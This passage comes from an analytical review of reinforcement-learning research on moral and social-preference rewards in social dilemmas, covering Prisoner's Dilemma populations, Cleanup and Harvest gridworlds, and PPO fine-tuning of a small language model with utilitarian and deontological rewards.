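In the 2019 experiment, every agent preferred cooperative partners, so a reputation for cooperating was useful. Here, only the selfish, utilitarian and malicious deontological agents clearly prefer cooperators, and the malicious ones prefer them as victims, while anti-utilitarian agents prefer defectors.

"Antisocial" is also an odd label for the inequality agent. It gets its full reward of 1 by exploiting a cooperator, but also by cooperating with a defector and ending up with nothing. Because it can be rewarded for being exploited, it is an excellent partner for a selfish learner, and selfish learners did often pick it.

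Each population had 16 agents, with eight of one type and one of each of the other eight types. This gave nine populations, and Tennant and colleagues ran each one 20 times for 30,000 episodes. Every agent picked one partner per episode, so each episode had 16 games. Throughout, the agents chose at random in 10 per cent of partner selections and 5 per cent of moves.

### How much the populations cooperated

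Populations with a utilitarian or kindness majority cooperated most, at about 70 per cent, followed by those with a deontological majority, at about 60 per cent. Equality and inequality majorities cooperated less, at about the same level as each other, and anti-utilitarian majorities cooperated least.

Cooperation stabilised sooner in some populations than in others. With a deontological majority, it fell to about 60 per cent within the first 1,000 episodes and stayed there. With a utilitarian majority, it remained around 60 per cent for the first 10,000 episodes and rose later. The kindness majority cooperated a lot at first, dropped to about 60 per cent near episode 9,000, and recovered by about episode 13,000. Tennant and colleagues think this dip occurred because defecting made an agent more likely to attract partners until enough others had learned to avoid defectors.

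These levels reflect every agent's moves, including those of the eight minority types, so they can misrepresent how the majority behaved. Deontological agents learned to cooperate almost all the time, and did so faster than any other moral type. Their population had a lower cooperation level because of the partners they chose. A game between an agent that always cooperates and one that always defects counts as 50 per cent cooperation.

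The equality majority looks better on the outcome measures. Its worse-off players received about as much as those in the utilitarian and kindness majorities, who averaged about 1.5, because few of its agents exploited one another. It also had the most equal payoffs of any population, although its average on the equality measure never rose above 0.7 out of 1, and half of this equality came from mutual defection.

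### Why deontological agents chose aggressive partners

In the population with a deontological majority, the deontological agents mostly picked anti-utilitarian and aggression agents as partners. These partners defected, but the deontological agents cooperated anyway and picked the same kind of partner again in the next episode. The deontological agents ended up with the lowest game payoffs of any type, while the two antisocial types did especially well.

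Tennant and colleagues attribute this "self-sabotaging" behaviour to the form of the reward. A deontological agent is penalised only for defecting against a player who cooperated last time. If its partner defected last time, no move can break the rule, so choosing defectors as partners is the safest way to avoid the penalty.

This account holds up, but only because the agents sometimes defect at random. A deontological agent that never did so would score 0 with any partner and would have no reason to prefer defectors. Five per cent of the agents' moves are random and half of those are defections, so a fully trained agent defects against a cooperative partner 2.5 per cent of the time. This lowers its reward by an average of 0.025 × 5 = 0.125 per game. Its reward is not lowered when it defects against a partner who has just defected.

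Although small, the difference of 0.125 is the agent's only reason to choose one partner over another, and it was much larger early in training. An agent that still defects half the time loses an average of 2.5 per game with partners who cooperated and nothing with those who didn't, so it can learn to avoid cooperators before it learns to cooperate with them.

The penalty explains the agent's choice of partner but not why it then cooperates with that partner. Both moves score 0 against a player who has just defected, so the agent could have defected to protect itself without breaking its rule. The cause may be the neural network, which uses the same weights for every state, whereas a table has a separate entry for each. Learning that defecting against cooperators is bad could therefore also lower the network's estimate for defecting against defectors. The paper doesn't test this.

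Partner choice gave the deontological agents a loophole like that of the delivery robot that stays in its charger. They satisfied a rule meant to protect cooperators by avoiding them. This affected their own payoffs and also gave the most aggressive agents in the population a steady supply of victims.

Replacing the penalty with a bonus for cooperating with cooperators would probably reverse this preference. Both rules would favour the same move once the partner had been chosen, but an agent could earn the bonus only by finding cooperative partners. A designer's choice to express a duty as a penalty or a bonus therefore matters much more when the agent can influence which situations it gets into than when its partner is fixed.

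### What changed the selfish learners

Selfish learners mostly defected in nearly all the populations, and by the end they cooperated only slightly more than their random moves alone would produce. With a utilitarian majority they cooperated more at first, but their cooperation rate fell to about 10 per cent in the second half of training. The exception was the population with an equality majority, where they cooperated close to 40 per cent of the time.

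Tennant and colleagues point out that the equality agents in this population also cooperated about 40 per cent of the time, and infer that this drove the selfish learner to do the same. That can't be the whole explanation, because if partners cooperate 40 per cent of the time whatever a selfish player does, the player earns on average 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 by defecting and only 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 by cooperating.

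A selfish player could gain from cooperating if its partners respond to its past moves. An equality agent wants to match its partner's move, and its best clue is the partner's last move. If it therefore cooperates more with agents who have just cooperated, a selfish player who cooperates gives up 1 point now but may meet a more cooperative partner next time. Meeting a cooperator instead of a defector is worth 3 points, so the selfish player comes out ahead once cooperating raises the chance that its next partner cooperates by about 33 percentage points. Utilitarian and kindness agents cooperate whatever the other player did, so they give a selfish player no such reason to cooperate.

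The paper doesn't report how the equality agents' moves depended on their partners' last moves, so this explanation is a guess. The evidence for the effect is also fairly limited, because each of these populations contained only one selfish learner, or 20 across the 20 runs. An average of 40 per cent could mean that all 20 cooperated about 40 per cent of the time, or that eight always cooperated and 12 always defected.

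The selfish-majority population may be more informative because it can be compared with the 2019 experiment, in which selfish agents that could choose among one another eventually learned to cooperate. Here half the agents were selfish. They had the same payoffs, the same rates of random choice and twice as many episodes as the earlier agents had needed, but they kept defecting. Most types still chose selfish partners about as often as any other, and only the malicious deontological and aggression agents avoided them.

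One possible reason is that the 2024 populations included moral agents that tolerated exploitation permanently, which gave selfish agents less reason to stop defecting. In an all-selfish society, nobody tolerated exploitation for long, so the agents had to develop Tit for Tat before the society could become cooperative. The malicious types and the smaller number of selfish agents may also have mattered. Nobody has run the experiment that would separate these causes, which would include only selfish learners and unconditional cooperators.

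### Whether moral agents are easy prey

The obvious objection to moral rewards is that selfish agents will exploit agents that have them. The pairwise results strongly support this objection for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they imply something worse about the people who build the agents.

Suppose two owners each choose either the selfish reward or a moral one, such as kindness, for their agent, and each owner collects their agent's game payoffs. According to the 2023 results, two kind agents earn 3 each per round once trained, two selfish agents earn 2 each, and a selfish agent facing a kind one earns 4 while the kind one earns 1. These are the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The moral reward solves the dilemma for the agents, but their owners now face it when choosing rewards, and the selfish reward is their dominant choice.

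Being exploited isn't a failure by the agent's own standards. A utilitarian agent that cooperates with a defector receives a reward of 5, where defecting would have brought 4, and the kindness agent earns its bonus for cooperating whatever the other player does. But the agent's payoffs may represent someone's money or safety, and that person bears the loss. The utilitarian reward also includes only the payoffs in the game, though a utilitarian ought to care that rewarding exploitation teaches the other learner to continue.

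Partner choice is a more practical answer, but in the two experiments that tested it, its effect depended heavily on the agents' preferences. It helped when every agent looked for cooperators and many also retaliated, but it hurt the deontological agents, who looked for defectors. A kindness agent earns 5 with any partner, so it gains nothing by choosing carefully. And under the 2019 rules, even an agent that chooses well may have to play with an exploiter that chose it.

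The equality agent addresses the objection more directly because it retaliates in effect. It is the only moral type whose owner does no worse than a selfish agent's owner when facing a selfish learner. The drawback is that two equality agents defect against each other for good in half of all runs. If they cooperate in the other half, each still averages 2.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while a selfish agent facing an equality agent gets 2. An owner surrounded by equality agents therefore has no reason to switch to a selfish agent.

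A selfish learner does not always learn to cooperate when its opponent retaliates. Tennant and colleagues also paired the selfish learner with a fixed Tit for Tat player, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it learned to defect in every run. Permanent cooperation would have been worth 30 to it, while defecting once and then returning to cooperation is worth 4 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.2, so a single defection lowers its long-run return by only 0.8. Defecting also brings an extra 1 immediately, and the agent's estimates of future rewards are still close to zero early in training, so they reflect the small long-run loss only later. Retaliation may still protect the agent that retaliates, which gets 2 per round instead of the 1 it would get by cooperating with a defector.

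The remaining option is to mix in some self-interest, which both studies leave to future work. Subtracting a penalty from the game payoff makes conditional cooperation the best policy in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, as long as the penalty is larger than the gain from defecting. This combined reward should also stop the deontological agent from preferring aggressive partners. With the population payoffs and ξ at 5, an agent that cooperates with a cooperator gets 3, or about 2.9 on average with random slips, while the best it can get with a defector is 1. It would therefore look for cooperators, as selfish agents do, but would also have a reason to cooperate with them.

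An agent with this combined reward would defend itself, but it would also exploit the other player whenever its rule allows. If the other player defected last round and is about to cooperate again, perhaps to make amends, the agent gets 4 for defecting and no penalty. A single random defection could also lead two such agents to retaliate against each other for many rounds. Whether they would stop depends on how much weight they give to later rounds, and on whether either of them learns that forgiving brings more reward.

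## Payoff-based preferences in simulated worlds with many players

Researchers have also tested payoff-based moral rewards in simulated worlds where agents move around a map and no single action counts as cooperating. To cooperate, an agent might have to leave an orchard, walk to a river and clean it for a hundred steps, and other agents may get most of the apples that grow as a result.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) identifies two difficulties for agents in simulated worlds with many players. Agents have to learn skilled behaviour and coordinate it as a group while the other agents are also learning. Each agent also has to connect selfish acts with harm that appears much later. Over a short enough period, selfish behaviour always earns an individual the most, so early experience encourages agents to act selfishly.

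### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues used two games that later papers reuse with small changes. Five agents move around a grid for 1,000 steps, and each sees only a 15-by-15 window around itself. Eating an apple gives an agent a reward of 1. An agent can also fire a beam that takes 50 from the reward of the agent it hits and 1 from its own.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field and depend on water from a separate river, which keeps filling with waste. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and above a certain level none grow. Each episode starts just past that level, so nobody can eat until somebody cleans the river. An agent has to leave the field to clean and earns no reward for it.

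In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. If an empty spot has three or more apples close by, an apple has a 5 per cent chance of regrowing there at each step, which takes 20 steps on average. With one apple close by, the chance is 0.5 per cent and the average wait is 200 steps. With none, the spot stays empty for the rest of the episode. The group does best if everyone leaves some apples in each area, but whoever takes the last one gets a point immediately.

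In Cleanup, a public goods dilemma, players cooperate by giving up some of their own reward to help the group. In Harvest, a commons dilemma, they cooperate by limiting how much they take from a shared resource.

Nobody can write a payoff table for Cleanup or Harvest, so Hughes and colleagues showed by experiment that both games are social dilemmas. In Cleanup, they created defectors by removing some agents' ability to clean. In Harvest, they created cooperators by preventing some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. They then measured what a cooperator and a defector earned for each number of other cooperators. These payoffs showed the same pattern of greed and fear that defines a social dilemma in a matrix game. Agents trained on the game reward alone did not reach good outcomes in either game.

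### When one prosocial agent is enough

A year earlier, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, had asked whether a designer who controls only one agent gains anything by making it care about its partner. Their prosocial agent receives

$$r = (1-c)\,p + c\,q$$

where p and q are again its own and its partner's payoffs, and c is its concern for the partner. This is the weighted reward p + wq on a different scale, so c = 1/2 corresponds to the utilitarian agent.

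In the Stag Hunt, raising c to 0.2 lowers how likely a partner must be to cooperate for hunting the stag to be worthwhile, from 50 to 20 per cent. Above c = 1/3 (equivalent to w = 1/2), hunting the stag is the dominant action. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in any two-player game of this kind, increasing either player's concern for the other makes the two more likely to learn to hunt together, and that enough concern in one player leads both to do so. The prosocial agent keeps hunting, and its selfish partner eventually learns that joining in yields 5 while deserting yields 4.

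An owner can therefore benefit from giving an agent a prosocial reward, the reverse of the owners' problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The proof assumes that the partner adapts, and Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that others may exploit a prosocial agent if the game isn't a Stag Hunt.

The advantage of a single prosocial agent also shrank in some larger games. With five agents on a star-shaped network, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group would hunt. When every agent played with every other, one prosocial agent had little influence. In a "weak-link" game, where the lowest effort among the five players determines everyone's benefit, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial. This makes sense because a player who raises its effort from 1 to 2 while the others stay at 1 lowers its own payoff without helping anyone.

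On small grids, whether one prosocial agent helped depended on what agents were likely to find while exploring. In one game, a player could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured, when picking it gave both players 2. One prosocial agent helped, because random play often led to a mature plant and a partner soon learned to wait. In another game, two agents had to step on a moving stag together to earn 5 points each, and an agent that stepped on it alone lost points. The stag moved towards the nearest agent, so early in training one agent usually met it alone. Even a prosocial agent then learned to keep away, so having one made little difference.

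### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

The one-round form of inequity aversion compares two payoffs that arrive together. On a map, one agent may eat an apple at step 10 and another at step 12, and comparing them step by step would make each look privileged in turn. Hughes and colleagues solved this by giving every agent j a running total of its rewards in which older rewards count for less:

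$$e_j^t = d\,e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here d is a number below 1 (in the paper, the product of the discount factor and another constant). If d is 0.9, the first agent's total has fallen to 0.81 by the time the second one eats, so the gap between them is only 0.19.

Each agent's reward is then its game reward minus penalties for the gaps, averaged over the other N − 1 players:

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{a}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j-e_i,\,0) - \frac{b}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i-e_j,\,0)$$

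As before, a is the dislike of having less and b the dislike of having more. Hughes and colleagues informally compare them to envy and guilt. Their strongest results came with a = 5 and b = 0.05. That b would be too small to matter in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it has to exceed 1/3, but here the penalty applies at every step until the gap closes. With d = 0.9, the penalties for leading everybody else by one apple are 0.05 + 0.045 + 0.0405 and so on, which add up to 0.5, or half the value of the apple.

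In Cleanup, groups of five agents that disliked having more than others reached a high total reward, and two of the five regularly cleaned large amounts of waste. Disliking having less than others had no such benefit. In Harvest, disliking having more brought a small improvement, and disliking having less brought a much larger one, even when only one agent in five had this preference.

Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to what agents can learn from each penalty. In Cleanup, an agent with too many apples can reduce its lead by cleaning, which grows apples for the others, and it soon learns this by trial and error. In Harvest, its lead depends on the exact arrangement of apples, which changes quickly, so it learns little from the penalty about which apples to leave. An agent that dislikes having less can instead fine whoever is ahead. In Harvest, the agents that are ahead tend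 to be those overharvesting, so they are fined at the right time to discourage it. In Cleanup, a fine doesn't make cleaning any more attractive.

Both effects depended on timing. When the researchers delayed the intrinsic reward, disliking having more than others no longer helped in Cleanup, and the fines in Harvest no longer worked as effective policing. This is good evidence that the preference helps by turning a distant harm into an immediate penalty, as well as by changing what the agents want.

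The agents in Harvest wasted a huge amount of reward on fines. In Cleanup, the agents that disliked having more than others were easy to exploit, so cooperation lasted only if most of the group shared this preference.

### Aiming for a share

Social psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a reward by expressing the division as an angle:

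$$\theta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\text{average reward of the others}}{\text{own reward}}\right), \qquad u = r - k\,\lvert\theta^{*}-\theta\rvert$$

The angle is 0° if the agent gets all the reward, 45° if it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° if it gets nothing. Each agent has a target angle θ\*, and k sets how much reward it loses when its angle differs from the target. The angle is calculated from running totals of reward, as in the work of Hughes and colleagues.

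The angle measures only proportions, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma both give 45°, and only the game reward r makes an agent prefer mutual cooperation. The "altruist" target of 90° is also odd, because an agent with this target gets its highest intrinsic reward when it has nothing, however little the others have.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches that never recover once empty. For each game, they trained 12 uniform populations, in which all agents had the same target of 0°, 45° or 90°, and 80 mixed populations, in which targets varied around an average between 15° and 75°. The table shows the average total reward of a group, with equality in brackets, where 1 means that everyone received the same reward.

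| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 (0.91) | 319 (0.64) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

The uniform altruists earned a high total reward in HarvestPatch but had the lowest equality there. Some agents had to eat the apples for the group to earn anything, so a few altruists specialised in collecting them, against their own preference, while most supported the group. Because total reward doesn't show this inequality, McKee and colleagues also compared the reward of the median agent, which was about 1.8 times as high in mixed populations as in uniform ones in HarvestPatch, and 3.4 times as high in Cleanup.

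They attribute the advantage to diversity, but the design makes this hard to establish. The best mixed populations had an average target of 75°, and no uniform population had that target. Agents that all aimed for 75° might have done just as well, since that target includes some reward for the agent itself. A more direct test is whether populations did better when their targets were more spread out. In HarvestPatch they did slightly better, if the average target was high. In Cleanup, where the mixed populations had their greatest success, there was no significant effect of this kind.

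There is better evidence that the targets influenced behaviour. In two mixed populations that the researchers examined closely, agents with higher targets left more endangered apples uneaten, kept further from others while harvesting, and cleaned more of the river. They also tended to go and clean while there were still apples to eat. A follow-up, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), examines how such varied preferences lead to varied policies, and whether learning among varied partners prepares agents for unfamiliar ones.

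### Altruism and fairness in one formula

Concern for others' rewards gets the river cleaned but may leave one agent doing all the work, while aversion to inequality doesn't by itself make anyone want a larger harvest. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, therefore combine the two. (The paper appeared online in July 2026 but carries the header of a 2022 conference, so the experiments are probably older than they look.) For two players, with c again the concern for the other, the reward is

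$$u = \big((1-c)\,p^{\rho} + c\,q^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}$$

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution function. The parameter ρ sets how much inequality between the two payoffs lowers the function's value, and changing ρ produces several rewards that other researchers have used separately. The table applies the function to the Prisoner's Dilemma with c = 1/2.

| ρ | Both cooperate (3, 3) | One exploits the other (1, 4) | Both defect (2, 2) |
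|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.25 | 2 |
| Close to 0 (geometric mean) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Very negative (minimum) | 3 | 1 | 2 |

An agent with ρ above 0 prefers to cooperate even with a defector, and one with ρ below 0 prefers to defect in return. Wei and colleagues write that an agent with ρ = 0 ignores inequality, but under their formula this is true at ρ = 1.

Wei and colleagues' second change is to apply their formula to each agent's discounted rewards from the current step to the end of the episode. Hughes and colleagues compare what agents have already received, so an agent that has just spent 50 steps cleaning looks poor even if a good harvest is about to follow. Wei and colleagues' program takes the later rewards from the recorded episode once it is over, so it counts the harvest in favour of the cleaning that made it possible.

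The main test was a version of Cleanup with two agents, in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. Wei and colleagues trained each type of agent ten times, with these results:

| Reward | Group reward per episode | Equality | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 310 | 0.77 | 9 |
| Average of both rewards | 180 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Own reward only | 120 | 0.34 | 0 |
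| Inequity aversion | 140 | 0.60 | 2 |

The agents rewarded with the average settled into the same arrangement every time, with one cleaning and the other eating nearly everything. This is consistent with a reward that doesn't depend on who gets the apples. With a reliable cleaning beam, the combined reward led both agents to clean in only six runs out of ten, so part of its success seems to depend on there being enough cleaning for both agents.

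When the two numbers were varied separately in Cleanup, more concern for the other agent increased total cleaning, up to a point where equality collapsed. More aversion to inequality left total cleaning about the same but divided the work and the apples more evenly.

The results for Harvest are weaker. Agents with the combined reward earned 720 per episode, compared with 580 for the average and 430 for inequity aversion, but each figure comes from a single random seed. Equality was at least 0.88 for every method, so a preference for fairness could improve it only a little.

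Wei and colleagues chose c = 0.7 for both games after a search, so the agents put more weight on their partner's payoff than on their own. Peysakhovich and Lerer had avoided values above 1/2 because an agent with such a value may harm itself even when this leaves the pair worse off. With a plain weighted average and c = 0.7, for example, an agent would give up 2 points so that its partner could gain 1. Nearly all the experiments also involved two agents with identical preferences, so they don't show whether the combined reward still works when the partner is selfish.

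### The problem of observing others' rewards

These rewards all require knowing what the other agents receive, which agents outside a simulation often can't observe. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) gives the example of autonomous vehicles from different manufacturers, which have no reason to report their objectives to one another. Hughes and colleagues let every agent in their simulation see every player's running total at every step. If a method works only with this information, its success doesn't show whether agents could learn to cooperate without it.

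Hughes and colleagues cited privacy as a reason not to train agents on the group's total reward. But the objection applies at least as strongly to inequity aversion, which compares an agent's reward with each of the others' and so needs every individual reward.

One could reply that an agent needs a reward only while it is learning. A designer could train it in simulation, where all players' rewards are available, and then fix its policy. This works as long as the policy doesn't take others' rewards as an input, but the agent can't keep learning from the partners it meets in the real world.

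Another solution is to base the moral reward on something observable, as rule-based rewards and the learned niceness reward of Eccles and colleagues do. Mohamed and colleagues also list methods that reward an agent for influencing others' actions, and methods in which agents exchange suggested actions but keep their rewards private. Inverse reinforcement learning is also an option, but it requires assumptions about how the others decide.

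Even accurate information about others' rewards can make learning harder. If an agent's reward includes the gains and losses of others whom its actions barely affect, those gains and losses are mostly noise, which Peysakhovich and Lerer expect to slow learning. Wei and colleagues list the same problem as a limitation of their method.

### Estimating others' rewards from one's own

Mohamed and colleagues propose that each agent estimate the others' rewards from its own experience. The agent trains a model to predict its own game reward from what it saw, what it did and what it saw next. It then feeds the model another agent's observations and action to estimate what it would have received in that agent's place. These estimates replace the others' true rewards in a standard formula, such as inequity aversion or simple benevolence, which adds a share of the others' average outcome to the agent's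 own reward.

An optional look-ahead adds the future reward the agent would expect in the other player's position. With it, the agent no longer treats a cleaner standing beside a recovering orchard as poor.

The researchers tried using the estimates to add a social term to the agent's reward, as in earlier work, and to change the learning update while leaving the reward alone. The learning algorithm makes an action more likely if things then went better than expected for the agent, and the second method also counts how they went for the others, relative to what was expected.

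The training still requires a lot of information, because each agent receives the others' actions and first-person observations. Competing car manufacturers seem as unlikely to share camera feeds as to share objectives, and a single company training all the agents could share their rewards too. But an agent can at least partly reconstruct what another sees and does by watching it, whereas it can't infer the other's reward as directly.

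The table shows results for Cleanup with five agents and for Commons Harvest, a game similar to Harvest, with seven. Each figure is the average of eight training runs. The estimated benevolence is the version used in the learning update.

| Preference and source of others' rewards | Cleanup, group | Cleanup, poorest agent | Commons Harvest, group | Commons Harvest, poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
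| None | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolence, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Benevolence, estimates | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates and look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

In Cleanup, the estimates were good enough to support cooperation. In the closest comparison, which isn't in the table, benevolent agents used the estimates in the reward in place of true rewards. The group earned 1,512 and the poorest agent again got nothing, so the estimates reproduced both the success and the unfairness of the true rewards. Moving the estimates into the learning update is what helped the poorest agent.

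Inequity-averse agents with less information did better than those with true rewards, and shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. But they also had the look-ahead, which roughly doubled their group's reward in Cleanup. Without it, they would have earned less than the agents with true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards are an obstacle because they make cleaners look so badly off that others stop eating, but acknowledge that they haven't tested this directly.

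The estimated rewards were least reliable in Commons Harvest, because the fine of 50 dominated what the model learned. Using true rewards there produced larger harvests, but under benevolence one agent took about 560 of the 657 points, and under inequity aversion the agents fined one another so heavily that the group's total was negative. A control that only rescaled each agent's own reward left the poorest agent with 31, more than any of the social preferences did.

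In a third game, Escape Room, a group can cooperate while the same members always lose out. With five agents, three have to pull a lever at the same moment, losing 1 each, so that the other two can leave and gain 10 each. The best total reward is 17. Several types of agent reached it, with or without true rewards, but the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode.

Mohamed and colleagues then gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated earnings over past episodes and reduced the value of its gains if it had been ahead. The agents began to share the cost, and the worst-off agent went from losing 1 per episode to gaining about 1.3. The group's total fell to about 13, because the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was. Each agent pulled the lever on the first step about 35 per cent of the time, apparently independently of the others, so exactly three pulled it in only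 18 per cent of episodes.

When the researchers restricted each agent's observations to a 15-by-15 window, the benevolent agents in Cleanup kept cooperating, but the inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead earned nothing. The reward estimates were as accurate as before, but the look-ahead had become unreliable because it had to estimate an agent's prospects from a small and unfamiliar part of the map. Adding the look-ahead to agents with true rewards had the same effect.

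All of this assumes that the same events are rewarding for everyone. To relax this assumption, Mohamed and colleagues made an apple worth 2 to two of the five agents in Cleanup, so an agent's model misjudges what an apple is worth to some of the others. Agents that estimated the others' rewards still divided the reward more evenly than agents given the true rewards, but neither kind adjusted for the difference in value. The two agents ate about as many apples as everyone else and ended up with about twice the reward. The experiment therefore can't show how much harm the misjudgement might do, since even agents with the correct values didn't act on them. It also leaves out the harder case, in which something that rewards one agent is worth nothing to another or harms it.

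## Moral rewards for language-model agents

The agents in the earlier experiments began with empty tables or untrained networks, so they learned about a game only by playing it. A large language model has already learned from a large amount of text before it receives any reward. It can read a description of a game, including both players' payoffs, and what it learns in one game may carry over to another described in similar words. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested whether the moral rewards from their earlier work could change such a model's choices.

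### The game as a prompt

In each round, the model received a short text about a game with another agent, in which it had to choose action1 or action2. The text included a payoff table and both players' last moves. It ended with a question about which action the model would take to get the highest possible score, and an instruction to answer with one of the two names and no explanation.

During training, action1 meant cooperating and action2 meant defecting, but the prompt didn't use the words "cooperate" or "defect" or mention the Prisoner's Dilemma. The game had probably appeared many times in the text the model learned from, and the researchers wanted the model to make a decision instead of repeating a memorised answer.

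The payoffs were 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when one player exploited the other. In the running example, an exploited player gets 1 and mutual defection gives 2 each. In a single round of either version, defecting gains a player 1, whatever the other player does. But cooperating raises the other player's payoff by 3 here, compared with 2 in the running example, so it raises the utilitarian reward by 2 instead of 1.

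### Training by PPO

Tennant and colleagues used Gemma2-2b-it, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions. They chose a small model partly because many future agents will have to run on people's own devices.

They trained it by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common way of applying reinforcement learning to language models. After the model plays a batch of rounds, the program raises the probability of answers that earned more reward than expected and lowers the probability of the others. PPO limits how much each update can change the model. A separate penalty keeps the model close to its original version so that it doesn't lose abilities such as writing coherent sentences.

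Each episode began with a random pair of previous moves. It lasted five rounds if the opponent was Tit for Tat, and three if the opponent was another language model that was also learning. A run had 1,000 episodes, so a model facing Tit for Tat played 5,000 rounds, half as many as the table-based agents of 2023. For each reward, the researchers trained five models with different random seeds.

Tennant and colleagues used the selfish, utilitarian and deontological rewards from their earlier work, with ξ now set at 3, and added a combined reward that subtracted the deontological penalty from the model's own payoff. Under all four, the model received a penalty of 6 for any answer other than the two action names. They could have restricted its output to those names, but feared that this might hide undesirable behaviour. The penalty also meant that the model could not benefit from refusing to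 play to avoid breaking the moral rule, because the penalty for refusing was twice as large.

### What each reward taught

Against Tit for Tat, the selfish models learned to defect, even though defecting earns less over many rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9, always cooperating with Tit for Tat earns a discounted total of 30 points, while always defecting earns only 13. The models probably learned to defect because training credited each answer only with the points from its own round, in which defecting always earns 1 more.

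The deontological models quickly learned not to defect against a cooperator, and avoided doing so nearly 100 per cent of the time. During training they also came to prefer cooperation in general, although their reward is the same for either move after an opponent defects. In later tests they mostly responded to defection by defecting, which their reward also allowed.

The utilitarian models learned to cooperate with Tit for Tat, though more slowly. Models with the combined reward cooperated and defected about equally often, and they learned not to defect against a cooperator.

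An even split between cooperation and defection is what one would expect from a model that had learned to reciprocate. Reciprocating is the best single-round policy under this reward because the penalty of 3 exceeds the gain of 1. Two players who copy each other's last move always cooperate, always defect or take turns exploiting each other, depending on where they start. If all four starting points are equally likely, each player cooperates half the time.

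When two language models learned together, the selfish and deontological results were similar, but the utilitarian and combined rewards led to slightly more defection.

### Unlearning a selfish strategy

Tennant and colleagues tested whether moral rewards could correct a model that had already learned to behave selfishly. They trained models on the game payoffs for 500 episodes, then on either the deontological or the utilitarian reward for another 500. They called this "unlearning", meaning that the model changes its priorities, not that it forgets how to defect.

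Cooperation increased after the switch, but it didn't reach the level of models trained on a moral reward from the start. Those models had twice as many episodes of moral training, so the shortfall may come from less training rather than lasting selfishness. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained only on the moral reward, after 500 episodes. The switch to the utilitarian reward also produced unstable behaviour, which the researchers attribute to slower learning under that reward.

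The paper gives two rather different accounts of how the corrected models behaved afterwards. In one place, they play similarly to models that had only moral training. In another, every model trained on anything except a purely moral reward does worse by moral standards. According to an appendix, models switched to the deontological reward tended to answer defection with defection, even when the prompt gave no payoffs. The experiment shows that a new reward can shift a selfish policy, but not how much of the old policy remains.

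### Moral regret and transfer to other games

After training, the researchers tested the models in the Prisoner's Dilemma and four other matrix games against an opponent that moved at random. They measured performance by moral regret, which is the highest moral reward available in a game minus the moral reward the model received. A deontological agent that never breaks its rule has a regret of 0. An agent that always defects against a random player breaks the rule half the time, so its regret averages 1.5 per round when ξ = 3.

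The models transferred well by the deontological measure. Those trained on the deontological reward almost never defected against a cooperator in any of the five games. The utilitarian models did about as well because they cooperated nearly all the time.

The deontological rule is easy to transfer to new games, however, because it depends on the other player's last move and not on payoffs. This isn't always desirable. In Defective Coordination, both players get 1 if they choose the move labelled "cooperate", 4 if they choose the move labelled "defect", and nothing if they differ. The rule penalises a model for choosing "defect" when the other player has just chosen "cooperate", even though both players would get the most if they both chose "defect".

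A utilitarian agent, by contrast, has to read the payoffs. The table shows the total payoff for each outcome, then the average regret of a player who always cooperates against a random opponent, and then the lowest average regret any policy could achieve. Both regrets are percentages of the game's highest total, which assumes that the "highest moral reward available" means the best outcome in the table.

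| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | Regret if always cooperating | Lowest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 17% | 17% |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | 31% | 31% |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 88% | 50% |

Tennant and colleagues report that all the trained models had lower utilitarian regret in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and higher regret in the other three games. The calculated regret for a player who always cooperates follows the same order. In the first four games, no policy could do better than always cooperating against a random opponent, so the choice of opponent explains at least some of the apparently weaker transfer.

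In Defective Coordination, by contrast, defecting against a random opponent produces an average total of 4, compared with 1 for cooperating. The utilitarian models still cooperated, so they failed to maximize their own reward.

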